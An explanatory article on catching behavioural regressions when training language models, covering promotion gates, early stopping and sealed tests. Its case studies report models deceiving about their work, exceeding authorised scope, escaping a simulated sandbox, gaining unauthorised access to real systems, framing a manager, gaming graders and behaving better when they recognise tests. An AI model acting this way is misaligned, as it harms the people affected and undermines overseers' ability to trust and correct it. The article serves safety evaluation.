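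A sensible compromise is to require non-inferiority for the few behaviours whose loss would be most harmful and to use reject-if-worse tests for the rest. The trainers should also limit how many candidates they submit. Suppose they submit ten checkpoints that have each lost exactly the margin on one behaviour. If they test each checkpoint with new prompts for both models, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes that behaviour's test.

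### Keeping the reference fixed

The reference against which checkpoints are compared has to stay the same throughout the run. If each checkpoint were compared with the one before it, a tolerance of 1 point per comparison would allow a loss of 10 points over ten checkpoints without any checkpoint failing.

If each released model becomes the next reference, small losses can accumulate across releases. Five releases that each lose 3 points would take correctness from 80% to 65%. Never updating the reference would allow later gains to be lost. If a later release reaches 90%, a checkpoint could fall to 77% and still be within 3 points of the original model's 80%. One solution is to raise the reference for a behaviour when a release is clearly better, but never lower it.

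The reference model's score is also noisy, which affects every comparison with it. If the trainers picked that model for its high score, they need to test it again on fresh prompts, or later checkpoints will seem to have declined. Verma also requires trainers to score the base model with the same script as the checkpoint rather than copy its result from a leaderboard.

### When a small test picks the checkpoint

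Verma learned from his search agent that test size matters. He first compared checkpoints on about 36 questions from each dataset, then switched to 500.

| Dataset | About 36 questions | 500 questions |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Natural Questions | 41.7% | 35.0% |

Both scores are for the same checkpoint, from step 750. Some neighbouring checkpoints also switched order, although the version of the agent he considered best stayed ahead.

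Chance could explain both drops. With 36 questions, the 95% margin of error for a single score near 50% is ±16.3 points. Both scores could also be expected to fall because Verma reported a peak. If ten equally good checkpoints were each tested on a separate set of 36 questions, the best score would overstate that checkpoint's accuracy by about 13 points on average. If two checkpoints truly differed by 5 points, choosing by score in this way would pick the worse one about a third of the time.

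Five hundred questions per checkpoint are too few to reliably detect a 5-point difference between checkpoints. Verma recommends that number for selecting checkpoints and writes that its margin of error, ±4.4 points, is small enough to see such a difference, but that margin applies to one score. The difference between two independent scores has a margin of ±6.2 points. Reducing it to ±5 would take about 770 questions per checkpoint, and detecting a true 5-point difference four times out of five would take nearly 1,600. Using the same questions for both checkpoints would also reduce the margin of error.

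A larger test doesn't correct for a change in evaluation conditions. Verma's two conflicting evaluations of his search agent both used 500 questions per dataset, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the gap of nearly 8 points. He suspects the cause is some combination of differences in the questions, tool descriptions, answer-extraction code, checkpoint files or search systems. A rejection rule that compared a checkpoint's score from one evaluation with a reference score from the other could falsely indicate a large decline or miss a real one.

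A checkpoint's score also depends on how the model generates its answers. In another of Verma's experiments, a fully fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model seemed to gain 16.7 points on AIME with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. When models trained this way could reason at length before answering, two versions scored 10.8 and 23.6 points below the untrained model. These results come from only 30 problems, with four runs each, so the exact size of the gains and losses is uncertain. The rule should include a test for each mode if users will run the model in both.

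### Verma's promotion gates

Verma turned these lessons into *promotion gates*, which a checkpoint must pass before it becomes the team's current model. He recommends setting the thresholds before training and checking them automatically.

| Gate | Condition | If the checkpoint fails |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out score | Beats the base model by more than the noise between runs | Don't promote |
| Test size | At least 500 examples | Test again |
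| Base model | Scored with the same script | Block |
| Entropy | Above a floor set for that task and model | Run a further test for regressions |
| Reward variance | Rollouts in a group still get different rewards | Block |
| KL from the reference | Below a ceiling based on stable runs | Block if a higher score comes with high drift |
| Format and tool calls | About 5% errors at most | Block |

The entropy gate is deliberately weaker than the others. It rejects a checkpoint for low entropy only if the reward variance has also collapsed and the held-out score has stopped changing. Some of Verma's runs had low entropy while their held-out scores were still improving, because the model was becoming more consistent in a useful way.

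These gates protect mainly against failed training and unreliable measurements. Only two of them, the held-out score and the share of format errors, directly measure what the model does for a user. A checkpoint could pass every gate even if the model had become ruder or stopped giving a useful warning. The limit on format errors is also absolute, so an increase from 0.5% to 5% would pass.

A difference in scores needs to exceed the noise between runs when a team is comparing training methods, but not when it is deciding whether to release a particular checkpoint. Verma estimates that repeating the same training with different random seeds gives scores with a standard deviation of about 5 points. By his formula, a comparison with one run of each method can reliably detect only a difference of about 20 points. For a release decision, the team doesn't need to know how a repeat of the run would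 have turned out, only to have enough test prompts to measure the checkpoint it has.

His plan for a web-browsing agent places gates between stages of training. After learning from examples, the agent must produce tool calls that a program can parse. After training on preferences, it must pass more safety checks than before. During reinforcement learning, its success rate in a test environment must rise without a collapse in entropy, and before deployment it must complete one real request from start to finish. These gates avoid wasting a later stage on a model that isn't ready for it. But each gate mainly tests the skill its stage was meant to add, so the agent's safety pass rate could rise in the second stage and fall unnoticed during reinforcement learning unless the team repeats the earlier tests at every later gate.

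The plan also includes a final evaluation that combines safety and task success. If it uses a weighted sum, a gain in task success could hide a loss of safety, so the team should reject any checkpoint that fails on either measure.

### Stopping early

If a behaviour improves at first and then declines, trainers can stop the run near the behaviour's peak. In the simplest version of *early stopping*, they test checkpoints at regular intervals, keep the best one so far, and stop after a fixed number of tests (the *patience*) without improvement.

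Karwowski and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a more principled rule. They treated the proxy reward and the true reward as directions and assumed that trainers know the largest possible angle between them. Their method stops training before further optimisation of the proxy could reduce the true reward, wherever it lies within that angle. The method has a mathematical guarantee, but it's hard to see how trainers could find the angle for a language model, so in practice they rely on held-out tests.

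Those tests do not reliably detect a flat peak. Suppose a pass rate rises during training from 70% to a peak of 80%, then falls along the curve that Gao and colleagues found. It would be down about 1 point when the policy is one and a half times as far from the starting policy as it was at the peak, and about 4 points when it is twice as far. With a separate set of 500 prompts for each checkpoint, a reject-if-worse test would usually miss the 1-point loss and would miss the 4-point loss about half the time.

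Trainers can also stop a run too early. In Verma's runs, reward and test scores lagged behind the model's real progress by about 50 to 100 steps, so he advises against stopping after a shorter flat stretch. That figure may not apply to other runs, and the maths model that Yuan and colleagues trained lost most of its accuracy in only five steps. If trainers save checkpoints frequently, they can wait to see whether a behaviour recovers and go back if it doesn't, although waiting uses some extra computing time.

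With several behaviours, there may be no acceptable checkpoint. If politeness drops below its margin at step 150 and correctness doesn't reach a useful level until step 300, every checkpoint fails on at least one of them. The trainers then need to change the reward or its weights.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update shows what can happen when a developer has evidence of a problem but no rule for acting on it. OpenAI finished rolling out the update in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first post on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

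The update included several changes, among them new ways to use user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new reward probably also increased sycophancy. OpenAI calls this an early assessment. It adds that memory sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory had a broad effect.

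Each change had looked beneficial in separate tests, but that is weak evidence about the combination because small side effects can add up. If three changes each made sycophantic replies 2 points more common, each would pass a 3-point margin alone, but together they would exceed it.

OpenAI did evaluate the combined model before release, with mixed results:

- Offline tests, which included tests of behaviour, generally looked good, but none of the tests used for release decisions tracked sycophancy.
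- In a small A/B test, which gave some users the new model, those users seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers thought that the model felt slightly off. However, the hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some of the testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

The A/B test was not fully independent of the new reward, because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and the reward came from the same kind of rating. A model that learned to win approval by agreeing with people could do well on both. The testers' doubts were vaguer, but they were based on different evidence.

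OpenAI's safety tests could block a release, but they focused mostly on harm that a malicious user might cause. The company used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block releases. When the experts' doubts conflicted with the other results, OpenAI had no agreed way to decide between them. It decided to launch because users had responded positively, and later called this the wrong decision.

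OpenAI watched early usage for two days, and by Sunday, April 27, it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality issues as possible reasons to block a launch, even based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, and even if A/B tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, promised to give hands-on testing more weight, and planned an optional early testing phase for some updates.

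The new policy allows vetoes, but the post doesn't set margins or state how strong a tester's impression must be to stop a launch. The company could make these impressions usable by deciding their consequences in advance. For example, if two testers independently report that something is wrong, it could delay the launch until someone has identified the behaviour and tested both models for it.

### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

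In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release a model after internal tests found problems. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and build it into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. The model was meant to handle more complex tasks with less human help.

In tests, GPT-6.1 Astra showed more deceptive behaviour than the previous model. It sometimes failed to report accurately what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised, without asking them first. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model tried to use external tools when this could create safety risks.

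The model had improved in other ways. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less prone to "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard. The improvement and the decline might be related, since a model that has learned to keep going may also be more likely to ignore a limit that prevents it from finishing a task. Jain didn't claim this, but Rai quotes Jain as saying that safety and alignment always involve a trade-off.

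OpenAI in effect treated staying within authorised limits and reporting honestly as requirements, because greater persistence didn't make up for failing them. It's less clear whether the company applied an absolute or a relative standard. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", which suggests an absolute one, but the finding about deception compares the model with its predecessor. Neither Rai nor NDTV Profit gives scores, margins or the size of the tests.

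The choice of reference model could have mattered a great deal. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. If the predecessor was GPT-6 Astra, as the name suggests, the new model could have been worse than its predecessor in these respects and still better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI later released a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Terra. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that it is more likely than GPT-5.6 Terra to stay within scope and to disclose its limitations honestly. This comparison doesn't show whether GPT-6.1 Terra matches GPT-6 Astra on either behaviour.

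The company also released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, whose system card thezvi quotes at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI also found that it had become less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safeguards), and then adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses. Leaving out obstacles seems close to the poor reporting that helped stop GPT-6.1 Astra, although the decline may have been smaller. Unless OpenAI publishes its margins, outsiders can't tell whether it held both models to the same standard.

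## Declines that pass every check

A team can track every component, use a held-out grader, read hundreds of outputs and enforce strict margins, and still release a model that has got worse. These checks cover a limited number of responses to chosen prompts. A decline may occur only in situations those prompts leave out, or so rarely that no sample contains it. The model may also behave better when a prompt looks like a test. Even a good test becomes less informative once the team has used its scores to choose many rewards and checkpoints.

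### Good behaviour in chat, bad behaviour near a grader

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that the company trained badly on purpose. The researchers trained an Opus-class model, one of the larger Claude models, on 80 real reinforcement-learning environments (tasks, each with its tools and a way of scoring the result). Every environment had a known flaw that a model had already exploited in a real training run or that reviewers had found a model could exploit. Tangermann's *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI* (2026) reports that the researchers considered this "a plausible proxy" for a real run without their usual efforts to prevent reward hacking.

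Alignment tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading failed to detect the damage, because the resulting model did no worse on them than the ordinary one. For example, it refused to help a user plan a terrorist attack. But when the researchers told it that a grader would score its answer, and made that grader visible, they could get it to give harmful help that it otherwise refused. In simulated cybersecurity tasks, where another language model produced the result of every tool call, it broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated outside systems. Neither the model from before this training nor any of several released Claude models did anything as severe in the same simulations.

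If a test mixes prompts with and without a visible grader, its average can hide the problem, just as a reward component's mean can. Trainers therefore need enough prompts with a visible grader to report them as a separate category.

An Anthropic study from November 2025 found a similar split. The researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to cheat, then trained it in real programming environments, where it learned to cheat. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the model also began to reason about harmful goals and cooperate with imagined criminals, although nobody had trained it to. Researchers call it *emergent misalignment* when training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly much more widely. Further training on human feedback only partly fixed the problem. The model then looked aligned in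 chat but remained misaligned in programming tasks, so a team that tested it only in chat would have concluded that the fix had worked.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In one version, they first trained the models on about 70,000 invented documents that described the cheats. The table shows how often the four runs that learned to cheat gave misaligned responses.

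| Run | General questions | Alignment questions | Monitoring scenario | Colleague scenario | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4% | 65% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 7B, second | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10% | 39% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 32B, first | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9% | 25% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 32B, second | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15% | 15% | 5.7% |

In the colleague scenario, the model works as a trading assistant and can gain influence by framing a human manager for breaking financial rules. On the general questions, the problem would have looked small in every run. The overall score, which matches an average over six tests, also doesn't show how often the first Olmo 7B model framed the manager.

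The reproduction doesn't show that reward hacking always has this effect. Two other models never learned the cheats from the documents, and misalignment varied widely between runs. Olmo 7B's overall score was not clearly higher than that of a control model trained without working cheats, because the control had drifted too. But the increase in the colleague scenario was significant for both Olmo models.

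### A checkpoint that gets worse in the next stage

Tests of a checkpoint may also give a false idea of how it will respond to further training. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. They hoped the model could then learn to hack without becoming misaligned in other ways. Their tests suggested that the documents had worked. The model described reward hacking favourably when asked directly, and continued to do so in debates and under adversarial prompts.

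They then trained it on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests that rewarded cheating. The four runs ended with misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for five runs without the documents. The documents had therefore made the outcome worse, although the earlier tests of the model's views had looked successful. One test result had been a partial warning, because the document-trained model was already more misaligned in a scenario about a new monitoring system.

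In the same experiment, describing reward hacking as acceptable in the prompt during the programming stage prevented the wider misalignment. Anthropic had found the same in 2025 and uses such *inoculation prompts* when training Claude. However, Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in the models they tested. These mixed results are another reason to repeat earlier tests after each later stage of training.

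Watching for odd behaviour inside the training environments can also help. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding too many disclaimers. The company discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint from before the model learned these habits, and changed the environments. This worked because someone recognised the notes as a symptom. In other cases, human reviewers wrongly dismissed automatic warnings about flawed environments, which then stayed in training too long.

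### When a model recognises the test

A test in the right setting can still mislead if the model responds differently because it recognises that it may be in a test. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness* and usually measure it by counting how often the model mentions a test in its written reasoning.

OpenAI and Apollo Research tracked this during part of the training of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The share of responses that mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests and stayed at zero on capability tests. The two organisations first reported the increase in September 2025. OpenAI adds in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that this part of training focused on capabilities and included no alignment environments.

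The increase is an unscored change, because no reward component measured how often the model mentioned tests. It may be a case of trait hitchhiking, if reasoning about how a task is scored tends to accompany successful answers. The increase can also distort the checks. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the test scenarios it doesn't recognise as tests, and in none of those it does. If it recognises 2% of tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 9.8%. If it recognises 20.6%, the measured rate is 7.9%. The measured rate falls by about two points even though the model's behaviour outside tests hasn't changed.

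In many of the alignment tests, o3's misaligned actions stayed about as common as before or became more common, even though the model reasoned more about graders and oversight. A model that recognises a test may still behave badly because it misjudges what the test rewards.

Experiments that edit a model's reasoning give mixed results. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes an experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI in which covert rule-breaking increased when they removed passages about being tested and decreased when they inserted such passages. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites later work on open-weight reasoning models, where similar edits had at most small effects on the answers.

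The effect on average scores also seems modest when researchers count only what models write. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) summarises a study by the company Goodfire and the UK AISI in which about 3% to 6% of responses mentioned a test. Models refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often in those responses. Multiplying the two ranges gives an increase of about 0.1 to 1.1 points in the overall refusal rate. Even this estimate may be too high, because the prompts that most resemble tests are often ones that models would refuse anyway. When Bharadwaj and Kirk compared responses to the same prompt, the difference in refusals varied a lot during training.

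These figures count only the recognition that a model writes down. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for unwritten recognition in the internal activity of six open models. At each model's best layer, a simple classifier distinguished test prompts from ordinary conversations with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no written sign of awareness, and the internal and written measures barely agreed on individual prompts. The classifier may partly have detected other differences, since questions from an honesty benchmark don't resemble everyday chats. Still, a low rate of written awareness is poor evidence that a model can't recognise a test.

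In one OpenAI test, the model has a strong incentive to falsify a log. Misaligned actions fell from 95.2% at the late capabilities checkpoint to 0.7% in the released o3, and reasoning about graders or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. Safety training may have taught the model to be honest for the intended reasons, or to stop writing down its reasoning about the grader. OpenAI was still working on a way to distinguish these explanations.

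### Testing whether behaviour follows the grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, propose a test that doesn't depend on written reasoning. They make two copies of a checkpoint and train each on invented documents. One copy's documents state that the grader rewards a certain behaviour and that OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The *grader gap* is

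rate of the behaviour when the grader rewards it − rate when the grader rewards the opposite.

If the first copy shows the behaviour in 80% of responses and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that follows the company's leadership would have a negative gap. Reversing the preferences matters because the documents might make a behaviour more common in both copies just by mentioning it often.

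The team applied the test to checkpoints from an o3 training run without safety training. The gap on coding style tended to grow during the run, while gaps between other authorities, such as users and leadership, stayed fairly small. In two honesty tests, the late checkpoint's behaviour depended far more than the early one's on what the grader rewarded according to the documents. A late checkpoint could therefore score well on honesty because it treats honesty as what is being graded, but be less honest when that cue is missing.

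To check the method, the team measured an open model that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards. Its gap on one coding feature was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Since even an unmodified model can have a large gap, trainers would learn more from changes between checkpoints than from a single measurement.

Trainers can also write new tests that look less like tests. Of the five safety benchmarks that Bharadwaj and Kirk used, the one with the most realistic and detailed prompts had the lowest rate of written awareness of being tested. That rate still grew by a factor of 2 to 2.5 during reinforcement learning, so realism delays the problem but doesn't remove it. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that a plausible task matters more than a realistic scenario. For the shop's assistant, this might mean copying the kinds of requests that customers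 send instead of adding detail to an unlikely dilemma.

Even accurate details can make a scenario less convincing. Hobbhahn describes a test involving a successor to OpenAI's o4-mini, whose reasoning kept rejecting the idea that such a model existed, so the testers had to change the scenario to fit the model's outdated knowledge. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

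### Severe behaviour that is too rare to sample

Some behaviours would be unacceptable even once in a million responses, but a sample small enough for people to read will almost certainly contain no examples of a behaviour that rare. Larger samples don't help much if the behaviour is rarer still. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that sampling nearly always gives an estimate of zero, whether the true probability is 10^−10 or 10^−20.

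In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts found these three incidents but missed another set of runs with internet access, which contained a fourth.

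The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, which flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. If each incident filled one transcript, a random sample of 300,000 would have had about a 0.25% chance of containing any of them.

The filter made the search practical, but it could only find incidents that left signs of internet access. The search found all four known incidents again, but this is limited evidence that it missed nothing, because a search with only a 47% chance of catching each incident would still find all four about 5% of the time.

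A behaviour that is very rare overall can be common in one setting. In another cybersecurity test, the UK AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, with its cyber safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of the 43 runs. At that rate, ten runs would have a 90% chance of showing the problem, but it is harder to think of the setting before the model encounters it in the real world.

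Anthropic concedes that its pre-release audits did not detect misalignment as severe as in the four incidents. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that the model can't solve within the permitted scope. This should make the behaviour easier to trigger, because agents often look for other routes when a task is impossible. But the company designed these tests after the incidents, so they are little evidence that targeted search would find a different severe behaviour in advance.

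A statistical forecast may help when testers already know which behaviour they are looking for. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. They found that the largest probability in a set of queries grows predictably with the number of queries. Suppose the largest is one in a million among 100 queries, one in 100,000 among 1,000, and one in 10,000 among 10,000. If the pattern continues, the query with the largest probability among ten million would produce the behaviour about one time in ten.

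The team's forecasts of behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as in the test. Such forecasts are much more informative than a count of zero. They still require a definition of the behaviour and a test set that resembles real use, so they wouldn't have identified an unforeseen problem such as the misconfigured internet connection.

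### Tests that wear out

Trainers usually rerun a good test after every change to a reward, on every promising checkpoint, and after each attempted repair. In Anthropic's work on automated alignment research, Claude submitted more than 150 attempts in a single run to reduce deception in a small model. With so many attempts to choose from, the best score reflects luck as well as quality.

Suppose a team tests many versions of the shop's assistant on the same 400 prompts. The average pass rate is 80%, so each score has a standard error of 2 points. The versions' real pass rates differ slightly, with a standard deviation of 1 point. If both kinds of variation are normally distributed and independent, the real share of the best version's apparent advantage is

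real variance / (real variance + error variance) = 1 / (1 + 4) = 20%.

| Versions tested | Apparent advantage of the best score | Real advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 10 | 3.4 points | 0.7 points |
| 50 | 5.0 points | 1.0 point |
| 150 | 5.9 points | 1.2 points |

With 150 versions, the team would expect to report almost 86% for a model whose real pass rate is about 81%. If the reference model's real rate were 84%, the chosen version could look like an improvement despite being about 3 points worse. All versions answer the same prompts and so share some of the error, which makes the exaggeration smaller than in the table. But rerunning the chosen version on those prompts won't remove the part of the exaggeration that comes from the prompts suiting it unusually well.

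Repeatedly repairing a model until it passes a test can make the test less reliable, even if its scores have no noise. Suppose each attempted fix has a 10% chance of removing a bad behaviour everywhere, a 5% chance of removing it only in situations like the test, and otherwise does nothing. If the team stops at the first version that passes, its chance of approving a model with a hidden problem rises from 5% with one attempt to about 32% with up to 20. Anthropic's 2025 model, which became aligned in chat but not in programming, is an example of a partial repair.

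OpenAI raises a related concern about developers turning failures it discovers after release into tests. Improving the model's scores on those tests may favour misbehaviour that the tests can't detect.

A *sealed test* is one that the trainers don't consult while choosing rewards and checkpoints. In the example with 150 versions, the chosen version would have an expected score of about 81% on a sealed set of 400 new prompts, not 86%. The set would be too small to confirm the real gain of 1.2 points, but it would usually reveal that the original figure was exaggerated. To detect partial repairs, the sealed set also needs situations that the team didn't use for the repairs, such as programming tasks if the team has been repairing the model with chat questions.

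Someone outside the training team can keep the test prompts sealed and report only a pass or fail, since detailed scores would help the trainers adjust the model to the test. Trainers should also set aside some of the failures they discover instead of using them all for repairs. Each time they change the model because of a sealed test result, they start selecting on that test too, so a team that expects several rounds of repairs needs several sealed sets and should keep at least one for the final release decision.
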